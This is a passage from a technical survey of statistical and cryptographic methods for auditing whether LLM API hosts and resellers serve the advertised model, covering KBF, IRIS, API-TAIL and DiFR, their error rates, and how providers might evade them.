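Zhu and colleagues found that their test also detects when a host uses the wrong temperature or top-p, which they regard as a strength. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, October 2026) describes the same sensitivity as a source of false alarms, because honest hosts often choose their own settings. Which view is right depends on what the evaluator is claiming. An evaluator who asked for a temperature of 1 and got 0.5 would want to know, but the wrong temperature isn't evidence that the host used different weights.

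TokenRhythm proposes that an unusual setting makes all of a host's replies slightly more or less predictable, while partial substitution adds a few replies that look very odd individually. Its test corrects for the overall shift, then counts the odd replies.

To measure how odd a reply is, the auditor runs it through the reference copy and notes the *surprisal* of each token, which is its log-probability with the sign reversed. An unlikely token has high surprisal. The auditor subtracts the average surprisal that the reference copy's own sampled tokens would have at that position, adds up these differences over the reply, and divides by the standard deviation of the total:

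$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

At position $t$ and temperature $T$, $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token in the reply, $H_t$ is the expected surprisal and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprisal. If the model in the one-token example wrote ten tokens, each with a 70% chance of Yes and a 30% chance of No, a typical reply would contain three Nos. A reply with eight Nos would score 3.45.

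The auditor doesn't know the host's real temperature, so the software tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores for the whole batch sum closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. In theory, only about 1 in 740 genuine replies would score that high.

Real hosts use settings that a change of temperature can't fully imitate, so the auditor needs a higher threshold. TokenRhythm ran the reference copy in 16 to 19 configurations that an honest host might use, varying the temperature and cutoffs, the precision (down to 4 bits), the default system prompt, and the penalties for repetition. For each configuration, it simulated thousands of audits and found the number of odd replies that an honest host would exceed at most 5% of the time. The threshold was the largest of these numbers, which was between five and eight odd replies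 out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

To measure false positives, TokenRhythm used 26 live endpoints that sold Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter. The test flagged one endpoint in 6.9% of simulated audits, the highest rate of the 26, and flagged most in well under 1%. Using live endpoints is a better check than simulations alone, but nobody independently confirmed that the hosts were honest. TokenRhythm relied on the hosts' disclosures and a short probe that checked whether they obeyed the temperature setting. If a host was secretly serving a substitute on a few requests, its low rate would mean that the test had missed the substitution.

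To measure the test's statistical power, the company mixed real replies from other models into replies from the reference copy. The table shows the chance, with a budget of 200, of catching a provider that answers 10% of requests with another model.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Replies up to 30 tokens | Replies up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
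| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 89% | 100% |

These are impressive results for 200 requests. In the one-token example, the auditor needed thousands because any single Yes or No could have come from either model. A whole reply contains enough tokens that one from another model family can often be detected on its own, so the number of requests needed grows more slowly as the substituted share falls. The test is much weaker against the previous release of the same model. On long replies, it almost never caught the version from the developer's platform, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. The paper doesn't explain why another host's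 version of the same model was so much easier to catch.

Under the same calibration, TokenRhythm's versions of the rank test and the MMD test had no power against 10% substitution on short replies. Their thresholds had to accommodate every honest configuration, including different temperatures, to which both tests are sensitive, so this result doesn't show that the tests never work. TokenRhythm also adapted both tests itself, and in the main comparison it gave the MMD test only two replies per prompt. In a separate check on Qwen with ten replies per prompt, which is closer to the original design, the MMD test still detected nothing. It would be useful for someone outside the company to repeat the comparison.

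Without the correction for temperature, power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and reply length. The auditor also needs the reference copy's full list of token probabilities. When TokenRhythm used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which is as many as some APIs return, power on the long Qwen replies fell from 69% to 8%. The odd tokens were usually further down the list.

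### Choosing a test

The best test depends mainly on what the evaluator thinks the provider might be doing.

| Suspected change | Reasonable choice | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A different model answers every request | MMD test on 250 replies | Detects unrelated models almost every time, and some close relatives about 75% of the time |
| 4-bit weights for every request | Rank test with 100 requests | Often detects them, but less reliably on Gemma |
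| 8-bit weights for every request | Log-probabilities, if the host returns them | Text tests mostly fail; the power of log-probabilities is unclear |
| A hidden system prompt | Rank test, or API-TAIL | Detects prompts that change the replies a lot |
| A different model answers 10% of requests | API-TAIL with 200 to 400 requests | Usually detects other families and smaller siblings, but can miss the previous release |

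API-TAIL is a poor choice for an evaluator worried about low precision because its calibration treats 4-bit weights as legitimate. All the Qwen and Gemma endpoints with 4-bit weights passed nearly every audit on short replies.

An evaluator who hopes to use log-probabilities should first check which ones the host returns. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, Google's Vertex AI and Hugging Face returned values for the five most likely tokens, Together AI returned one value per token, and Nebius returned none. An auditor with values for the entire vocabulary could work out the width of the model's internal layers and recognise the model from the pattern, but no well-known provider offered that. Where log-probabilities are available, the evaluator should run the reference copy on the host's GPU type and inference software version, if the host will disclose them.

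API fees are rarely the main expense. Each TokenRhythm audit cost less than 16 cents, and scoring 200 replies took between two and eight minutes on one GPU. Calibration takes longer. The short Qwen test alone needed about 72,000 replies from the reference copy. The evaluator can reuse these replies for every host of the same model, so calibration makes more sense for a group monitoring many hosts than for someone checking one endpoint. Running a reference copy of the largest open-weight models requires a server with several GPUs.

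All of these tests fail if the provider recognises them. The rank test and API-TAIL need only one reply per prompt, so the evaluator can draw their prompts from the evaluation and use the same requests for both the identity check and the score.

### How honest hosts get accused

Some false positives come from trivial differences in formatting. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test reported a difference in every trial, while the rank test did so in only 19%. They found that the service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. The Hamming kernel compares characters position by position, so the missing space shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

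The evaluator's own hardware can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of GPU under their own control. Both tests should have had a false positive rate of 5%, but the rate was 6% to 9% for the rank test and 8% to 14% for the MMD test. Evaluators should measure this effect by running the same test on a second machine of their own before they test a commercial host.

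Default settings are harder to allow for because the auditor may not think of them. When TokenRhythm left repetition penalties out of its calibration, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. An earlier study by the company had found that this endpoint applies such a penalty. Even with the full calibration, the test flagged another host in 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones. That host adds its own system prompt and says so in its documentation.

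Even when a test is well calibrated, a large share of its accusations will be false if few hosts are dishonest. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 endpoints substitute models, and a test has 70% power and a 5% false positive rate. It will flag about 35 of the dishonest endpoints and 48 of the 950 honest ones, so more than half of the accusations will be wrong. If the auditor repeats the test on the flagged endpoints with new prompts, about 25 dishonest and 2 honest ones will fail again. But this assumes that the honest endpoints failed by chance. An honest host that leaves out a space in the prompt or applies a sampling penalty will fail both tests for the same reason.

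The auditor should show the host the result and ask about its settings before publishing an accusation. A dishonest host could invent an excuse, but the auditor can test it using the reference copy. For example, if the host says it applies a repetition penalty, the auditor can run the reference copy with the same penalty and see whether the difference disappears.

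## Testing the endpoint of a closed model

Nobody outside the developer can run a reference copy of a closed-weight model such as GPT-5. An outside auditor can compare a suspect endpoint with the developer's API, or compare an endpoint with its past replies. Both comparisons assume that the developer served the model it advertised. If a developer advertised a 16-bit model but had always served everybody a 4-bit one, a reseller that forwarded requests faithfully would match the developer's API, and the API would match its replies from last month.

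### Three resellers and 24 endpoints

Zhang and colleagues compared shadow APIs with the developers' own APIs in late 2025. To find the services, they started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Ninety-two of these projects used language model APIs, and 21 of those called at least one shadow API, typically by replacing the official web address with a reseller's and keeping the official model name. They then searched GitHub for other code with the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services. They excluded companies that disclose where requests go, such as OpenRouter.

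This search found the 17 services. The researchers tested three of them, which they call A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, compares an endpoint with a library of known models to find the closest match. At the 11 endpoints that failed, the closest match was not the advertised model.

The researchers also gave the endpoints ordinary benchmarks, and the results often disagreed with the fingerprints.

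| Service and claimed model | Closest match | Score compared with the official API |
|---|---|---|
| A, DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before it answers | 39 points lower on competition mathematics |
| A and E, GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 to 8 points lower on competition mathematics |
| A, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 points lower on competition mathematics |
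| A, E and H, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 47 points lower on medical exam questions |

For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the fingerprint and the score both suggest a cheaper model. The GPT-5 result is hard to believe, because the fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, and a model with 9 billion weights shouldn't come within 8 points of GPT-5 at competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 3.3% when the researchers ran it on the same test. The fingerprint may be wrong, as GLM-4-9B was the nearest entry in the library but not a close match. Or the services may have sent the fingerprinting prompts and the mathematics questions to different models. Two other mismatches are also doubtful. Service A's GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o and service H's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, but a reseller has little reason to replace a cheap model with a more expensive one.

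Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on the medical questions through Google's API and about 37% through each of three resellers. Its fingerprint was correct everywhere, so an auditor who checked only the model's identity would have passed all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

Safety results also differed. The researchers used a second model to score how harmful each reply was, from 0 to 1. When they disguised harmful requests by reversing the characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the resellers. Someone who tested it through a reseller would have underestimated how vulnerable the official version is to this attack. Under a different attack, GPT-5-mini's harmfulness score doubled at service A, but only from 0.02 to 0.04.

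Prices varied among endpoints that matched a different model from the one advertised. Service A charged the official GPT-5 price for an endpoint that matched GLM-4-9B. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for a GPT-4o-mini endpoint that matched Qwen2.5-7B. Service A also charged about seven times the official price for a Gemini 2.0 Flash endpoint that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Price didn't predict how much accuracy an endpoint lost, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a connection.

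Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three honest and three not. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. But *KBF* reports that LLMmap flagged five of 16 honest endpoints. That test used a library with many closely related models and counted any nearest match other than the claimed model as a failure. Zhang and colleagues write that a match "supports but does not prove" which model is running.

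### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Nearly every model knows the boiling point of water, so asking for it reveals nothing about which model answered. If a fact is too obscure, the same model may guess differently each time. Between these extremes are facts for which a model repeats one answer, right or wrong, that other models often don't give. *KBF*, short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint", uses such facts to test resellers:

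1. The auditor asks the official API to propose obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and the half-lives of drugs.
2. The auditor asks for each fact several times under different settings and keeps those with consistent answers, for example within 3 °C for a boiling point. The auditor can also drop facts for which a cheap model gives the same answer.
3. The auditor asks for the remaining facts once more and counts how many answers changed. From this count, the auditor calculates $p_0$, a 99% upper confidence limit on how often the genuine model departs from its recorded answers.
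4. The auditor sends the same questions to the suspect endpoint. If $k$ of its $n$ answers differ from the recorded ones, the endpoint fails when

$$\Pr[X \ge k] < 0.05, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0).$$

For GPT-5.4, the researchers kept 317 facts, and about five answers changed in step 3. That makes $p_0$ about 4.1%, so an endpoint fails if 20 or more of its answers differ. A much cheaper model would fail by a wide margin, since GPT-4.1-nano gave different answers to at least 72% of the facts recorded for each of six flagship models.

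The researchers tested 16 models against each other. The test caught all 155 swaps in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier. It didn't flag any of 16 endpoints that served the claimed model, or any of 28 more that the researchers tested in September 2026. Zero false alarms across 44 endpoints is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 7%. An audit cost 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 and 67 cents for GPT-6 Astra, not counting the cost of collecting the facts.

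Hidden system prompts are less of a problem for the knowledge test than for most tests. The researchers tried it on five models, each with six set-ups that a reseller might use, varying the temperature and adding instructions such as a customer-support role. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while the MMD test from *Model Equality Testing* raised 29. That comparison is a little unfair to the MMD test, because a hidden prompt does change the distribution of replies. However, when the researchers told Kimi K2 to give approximate answers, 20% of its answers differed and the honest endpoint failed the knowledge test.

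The test also can't show what precision a host uses. All nine lower-precision endpoints that the researchers tried passed it. It can miss partial substitution too. In simulations with two rounds of questions, a budget model had to answer 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models, for the test to reach 95% power. For substitutes closer in quality to the claimed model, the share had to be 22% to 55%. A provider that diverted a tenth of its traffic to a substitute would have a good chance of passing.

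The researchers tested 42 endpoints at 11 resellers, and 12 failed. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Seven resellers sold these models at both a low and a higher price. The lower-priced Opus endpoint failed at five of the seven, and the higher-priced one failed at one. Price may therefore be informative when a buyer compares two offers of the same model from one reseller, even though it was not informative in the shadow API study, which compared different models and services.

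### Random strings and a fixed budget

An auditor who can send only 80 queries needs to know beforehand whether 80 are enough. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes a method for this called IRIS, which prompts an endpoint for short random strings, such as eight random digits. Language models are bad at generating random strings, and their biases differ from model to model.

The auditor first collects strings from the official API and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to distinguish them by features such as how often each digit appears or repeats. A string that looks sufficiently unlike the claimed model's counts as a tell. The auditor then measures how often the genuine model and each substitute produce tells. Before querying the suspect endpoint, the auditor can use these rates to calculate how many queries the audit needs. That number may be impractically large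 if two models are very similar.

The same rates give an estimate of the share of requests that the provider substitutes:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{f - a}{q - a},$$

where $f$ is the proportion of tells from the suspect endpoint, $a$ is the genuine model's rate and $q$ is the substitute's. Suppose that the genuine model produces tells 5% of the time and the substitute 55% of the time. If 16 of 80 replies are tells, $f$ is 20%, and the estimate is $0.15/0.50$, or 30%. If the auditor doesn't know which substitute the provider uses, setting $q$ to 1 gives a lower limit, in this case about 16%.

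The researchers tried this with 17 models on OpenRouter by mixing real replies from one model into another's. With 80 queries and 30% of requests substituted, IRIS caught the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. This average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that looked different enough in calibration. If IRIS caught none of the other 54, its average across all 272 would be 68%. Many of those 54 pairs are closely related models, and a provider might be most tempted to substitute a cheaper related model.

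IRIS also reacts to differences between honest hosts. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that sold the same open-weight model, which the researchers attribute to differences in precision and kernels. They present this as a success, and it would help someone choose a host, but it makes IRIS risky as grounds for accusing one. In the tests for *KBF*, IRIS flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints and also wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock. KBF is a competing method and its developers ran those tests, so an independent comparison would help.

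### One-word answers

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten simple prompts and reduced each reply to a single word. The prompts included picking a random number from 1 to 100, naming a favourite colour and flipping a coin. He gave each prompt in four languages, usually 30 times. On a typical prompt, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time. Collecting the data cost less than $35.

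To compare an endpoint with the official API, the auditor calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answer distributions for each question and averages the results. The divergence is 0 if both return each answer at the same rate, and 1 if they have no answers in common. If the official API returns "heads" 90% of the time and the endpoint returns it 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.09. The auditor rejects the endpoint if the average exceeds a cutoff.

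A lower cutoff catches more substitutes but also flags more endpoints serving the advertised model. When the cutoff was set so that these two kinds of error, missed substitutes and false flags, were equally frequent, each error rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language (about 600 queries) and 10.6% with eight combinations (about 120 queries). These rates are low enough for deciding which endpoints to investigate further, but too high for a public accusation.

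The real false positive rate is probably higher than Bruckner's estimate. He made the estimate by comparing two halves of one model's answers, all collected over the same period. Answers from two honest hosts would differ more than those halves did. When he compared different hosts of the same model, 10 of 34 pairs differed by as much as two different models might. Some of those hosts may have been dishonest, but his data don't show whether dishonesty or different software caused the differences.

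The method also requires the model to answer directly, without hidden reasoning first. Bruckner had to exclude models whose reasoning he couldn't switch off, such as OpenAI's o-series, so auditors can't use the method on some closed models they might want to check.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

Some endpoints for AI agents return only a tool call and no text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by the tools it prefers. It uses 20 scenarios, each with several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event. The request is neutral ("schedule a meeting"), the tool descriptions are equally long, and the order of the tools is random. The auditor runs each scenario 50 times on both endpoints and uses a version of the MMD test to compare how often each endpoint picks each tool.

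The tool test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and all 36 pairs among nine closed OpenAI models. It raised no false alarms when the researchers compared each of these 45 models with itself. The MMD and rank tests also distinguished all 630 pairs, so the tool test's main advantage is robustness to hidden system prompts. When the researchers added such prompts to honest endpoints, the tool test's false positive rate was 7%, compared with 67% for the MMD test and 53% for the rank test. They tried this on only five models.

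An honest host could still fail the test because of faulty software. The test counts a missing or malformed tool call as a separate choice, so the template fault that made most of Kimi K2's tool calls fail on vLLM would look like a change of model.

### Marked summaries and passive evidence

If the developer cooperates, an auditor can mark the model's output in advance. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* applies this to the short reasoning summaries that some models return with their answers. For each model, the auditor secretly chooses about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes those tokens appear more often in the summaries. Later, the auditor counts the chosen tokens in a summary and compares the result with the claimed model's usual count.

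On four open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, average power ranged from 97.5% to 100% across subjects, at a 1% false positive rate. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced this to 79% on average for mathematics. In the worst case, a substitute trained on the marked summaries passed as the claimed model 63% of the time. A provider could also avoid the test by using the genuine model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. An honest provider could fail the test, since most of the models failed when the researchers served them at 8 bits instead of 16.

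Kim and Lee's passive method uses no special prompts that a provider could recognise, but it needs log-probabilities, which many closed APIs don't return.

### When the provider spots the questions

None of the active tests looks much like normal use. Few customers ask for 600 one-word answers, 80 random strings or 1,000 choices between equivalent tools. Bruckner argues that his questions are ordinary and easy to paraphrase. That is true of each question, but hundreds of them from one account are still unusual. If the provider recognises a test, the two-worlds argument applies.

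Questions about obscure facts are easier to disguise. The standard version of *KBF* sends ten fill-in-the-blank questions at a time, but *KBF* also tests a version that asks single questions in natural language. On five models, this version caught all ten substitutions tested and raised no false alarms. The auditor can also generate new facts for each audit and keep them private.

A provider could instead train the cheaper model to imitate the expensive one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites a project called GhostPrint that fine-tuned a weaker model to fool fingerprinting audits. Imitating the expensive model is much easier on a fixed set of questions than on questions the provider hasn't seen, which is another reason to keep replacing the test questions.

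### Dating a silent change

An auditor can also repeat one of these tests on the same endpoint to find out when a model has changed without an announcement. *KBF* recorded answers from 16 models in March 2026 and kept retesting them. All 16 passed for seven weeks. In the ninth week, the share of Qwen3.5-397B's answers that differed from the recorded ones had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and its official API showed the same shift. When 11 of the models were retested on 10 September, GLM-5's share had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

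The earlier checks, the last on 18 May, hadn't flagged GLM-5, so the change could have happened at any time over nearly four months. Nobody can go back and query the June version. An auditor who wants a more precise date has to be collecting answers already when the change happens.

A small daily check would be enough to detect a change. The researchers had 405 facts for GLM-5, so an auditor could ask about a different 60 each day and cover them all in a week. The auditor could treat eight or more differences among the 60 as a warning. If 4.2% of answers normally differ, that would happen by chance about once in nine months. If the rate jumped to 16.5%, the auditor would have about a 79% chance of detecting the change on the first day and a 96% chance by the second. These figures assume that each day's answers are independent. After a warning, the auditor could ask all 405 questions at once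 to confirm the change. At the prices the researchers recorded, 60 questions a day would cost less than ten cents even for GPT-6 Astra.

This schedule works best for a sudden, complete switch. If the developer moves customers to a new version over several weeks, the share of different answers will rise gradually, and the auditor can report only a range of dates. The auditor might not detect a switch to lower precision at all. For APIs that return log-probabilities, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* mentions an alternative, Log Probability Tracking, which monitors the average log-probability of a single token.

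The auditor also has to work out who made the change, which is easier if they send the same questions to the developer's API and to a reseller on the same day. If both sets of answers change, the developer probably updated the model or its settings. If only the reseller's answers change, the reseller probably caused it, though the cause could be a new system prompt rather than a new model. Old reference answers can lead to a false accusation. For example, an auditor who compared a GLM-5 reseller's answers in September with the official ones from March would have flagged a reseller that was forwarding every request to the real model.

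## Recomputing a sample of replies

A provider that recognises a test can answer it with the genuine model. It can't do this if the replies to check are chosen only after they have been sent. The provider logs its traffic, and a checker who has the model's weights later re-runs a sample of the logged requests. The sample can include ordinary customers' requests, which an outside tester never sees.

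### Commit first, then draw

The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider records each request, its reply, the sampling settings and the *seed*, the number that starts the software's random number generator.
2. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the log. This is typically a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a different log with the same hash.
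3. The checker picks entries at random, and the provider hands them over with evidence that they belong to the committed log.
4. The checker runs the claimed model on each entry and measures how far the results disagree.

Step 2 comes before step 3 because any change to the log after the provider has published the hash would be detectable. If the order were reversed, a provider that had served a cheaper model all week could wait for the draw, run the genuine model on the chosen requests and write those results into the log. If the checker drew 300 replies out of a million, the provider would have to run the genuine model on only 0.03% of the requests.

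The provider can prove that an entry belongs to the log without handing over the whole log. In a *Merkle tree*, the software hashes every entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the published value, is left. For a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to link any entry to that value.

Anyone with enough GPUs can recompute replies from an open-weight model, but only the developer or somebody it trusts with the weights can do so for a closed model. A developer could check a cloud company that runs its model if the cloud company shared its log. A developer that serves its own model can recompute replies to find bugs, but outsiders would have to trust its report of the result. To convince them, the developer could let an evaluator work inside the company, or prove the result without revealing the weights.

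### Making random replies comparable

At a temperature of 1, two honest runs of the same prompt usually produce different text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get around this by giving the provider and the checker the same seed. Most modern inference programs, including vLLM, choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, the software picks the token with the largest

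$$z_i + T g_i,$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is a random number from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution. Over many draws, this gives each token the same probability as the usual temperature formula. With the same seed, the checker gets the same $g_i$, so only a difference in the scores or settings can change the choice.

The checker feeds the prompt and the logged reply through the model in one pass, rather than generating a new reply, and works out which token the model would have picked at each position given the logged tokens before it. A rounding difference that changes one token therefore doesn't change the ones after it. The model can also process the tokens in parallel, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them.

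The method, Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), scores each logged token by how far its total falls short of the checker's choice:

$$\delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_c + T g_c).$$

Here $v$ is the token the checker would have picked and $c$ is the one in the log. Suppose the totals are 2.1 for "Yes", 2.0 for "No" and −1.5 for "Maybe", so the checker would pick "Yes". If the log has "Yes", $\delta$ is 0. If it has "No", $\delta$ is 0.1, which a small rounding difference could explain. If it has "Maybe", $\delta$ is 3.6, which is much harder to explain that way. The checker caps very large values of $\delta$ and averages the results over many tokens.

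Recomputing needs many tokens because most of them match even when the weights or the seed are wrong. With the right weights and seed, 99% matched on the two smaller models tested. On the third, the share ranged from 95% to nearly 100%, depending on the hardware and software, so the paper's general figure of "over 98%" is too high for some set-ups that use the right weights and seed. When the models were compressed to 4 bits, 92% to 93% of tokens still matched. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% matched, because a model usually gives one token nearly all of the probability.

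### How honest noise sets the threshold

Karvonen and colleagues measured how much disagreement is normal by running each model honestly on two types of GPU, on one or four chips, and in two inference programs. They then changed one setting at a time and looked for batches of tokens with more disagreement than the honest ones.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, as the area under the curve (AUC) limited to false positive rates below 1%. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The "cache" is where the software stores its work on earlier tokens.

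| What the provider changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's abstract gives an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but that figure covers all false positive rates. With the 1% limit, the checker needs closer to 1,000 tokens. That is still only a page or two of text. The 8-bit result is also a clear improvement on the text tests, which mostly failed to detect 8-bit weights. (The paper's detailed statistics show similar scores for 8-bit weights and an 8-bit cache.)

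The method missed the change in temperature because its effect was smaller than the variation between honest runs on different GPUs. When the checker used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change.

One honest set-up ran the Qwen model at full precision in Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. Its average score was 0.06, slightly higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights in vLLM, although the 4-bit replies contained more tokens that the checker's settings ruled out entirely. The researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest set for this model. Leaving them out makes sense if the provider has promised to use vLLM, but otherwise an honest provider could fail the check. The provider and checker therefore need to agree beforehand on which hardware and software count as honest.

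An average can also hide a rare fault. In one test, the software picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Averaging the scores did not detect this on the Qwen model, but counting only the most extreme scores did, with 10,000 tokens.

If the provider won't share seeds, the checker can use the average surprisal of the logged tokens instead. This takes roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as quantization, and a provider can evade the check by adjusting the temperature until the average matches the expected value. Token-DiFR still worked when the researchers tried this. They haven't tested it with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. For that, the provider would probably have to log which tokens the large model accepted.

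A model makes no random choices at temperature zero, so an outsider can check an open-weight host today without a shared seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's looked like the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. At least two of the three used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest host could pass this check by using the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

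### Fingerprints of the model's internal activity

A matching token gives little information about the computation that produced it. Activation-DiFR, the paper's second method, compares *activations*, the numbers that the model computes internally. A modern model has at least 4,096 of these per token at the layer being compared, so the provider multiplies them by a random matrix to get a *fingerprint* of, say, eight numbers. The checker generates the same matrix from a shared seed, computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Such random projections roughly preserve distances, so different activations usually give different fingerprints.

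On the same Qwen model, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights and 16 to detect an 8-bit cache, with the false positive rate again below 1%. But fingerprints don't show how the provider chose the tokens. The provider could write the reply with a cheaper model, run the genuine model over the finished text and log the fingerprints from that run. The researchers argue that this would cost as much as serving the genuine model. But they also estimate that processing finished text is three to five times as fast as generating it, so the provider might still save money. They suggest using both methods together, which seems wise.

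An earlier method, *TOPLOC* (2025), stores the largest activations from the model's last layer in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It reports 100% accuracy and no false positives in detecting changes to the model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues dispute this for quantization, because TOPLOC uses one threshold for every model. When they fitted a threshold to each case, TOPLOC's fingerprints did detect an 8-bit cache, so the weakness seems to be mostly in the threshold. The fingerprints still took up more space than Activation-DiFR's for the same accuracy.

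*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model with text generated on computers that the organisers didn't control. The organisers used TOPLOC to check the text in batches, rewarding valid batches and penalising invalid ones. Checking a batch was up to 100 times as fast as generating it, and they could save more time by checking only a random sample. Because contributors didn't know which batches would be checked, they had a reason to do all the work honestly.

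### Checks that don't need the weights

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called SVIP. It trains a small extra task for each model, and the correct result depends on a secret that a trusted intermediary gives to users. The provider can pose as a user and try to work out the secret, so the intermediary has to keep replacing it.

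*IMMACULATE* is designed for closed models. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model and sends a commitment to the token scores with every reply. The auditor poses as a customer and asks for proof as soon as a reply arrives. The provider must then recompute the reply at full precision and prove how far the new scores are from the committed ones. The auditor sees only the size of the differences, not the weights. In the prototype, the recomputation ran inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip meant to keep the machine's owner from altering what runs there.

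The method proposed by Anchuri and colleagues checks a small part of the computation instead of repeating it. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, and for each reply the provider commits to all the activations. The checker picks one output value at random and asks for the weights and activations that feed into it, then confirms that

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij} a_i\Big),$$

where $a_j$ is the chosen value, $a_i$ are its inputs, $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The checker then picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the step, layer by layer, back to the prompt. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. A full cryptographic proof took 388 seconds on the same machine.

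This speed comes with weaker guarantees. If a provider changes a single activation in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it. A 95% chance of detecting the change would take about 12,000 paths, or about 40 gigabytes of proofs. The researchers tried several ways to forge a passing record and none worked, but they haven't solved the problem of a provider that can return any text it likes. The proofs also reveal some of the weights, which a developer of a closed model may not accept.

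| Method | What the provider hands over | Cost | Reported detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Requests, replies, seeds and sampling code | One pass through the model per checked reply | 4-bit weights within about 1,000 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | A short fingerprint of the activations | 0.4 to 30 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache almost perfectly | 4-bit weights within about four tokens |
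| TOPLOC | The largest activations, in compact form | About 8 bytes per token | 100%, by its own account |
| IMMACULATE | A commitment with each reply, and a proof if audited | Up to 1% of throughput; each audited reply takes 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference | 1.3% to 10.3% of 8-bit replies; 42% to 99% of replies from a smaller model |
| Anchuri and colleagues' method | Weights and activations along a random path | About 3.4 megabytes per proof | Distinguished the chat version of Llama 2 from the base version on every path tested |

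### What a provider can leave out of the log

A commitment prevents the provider from changing the log, but it doesn't ensure that the log is complete. If the provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model and doesn't log them, every logged reply will be genuine, and the audit will find nothing even if the checker recomputes the entire log.

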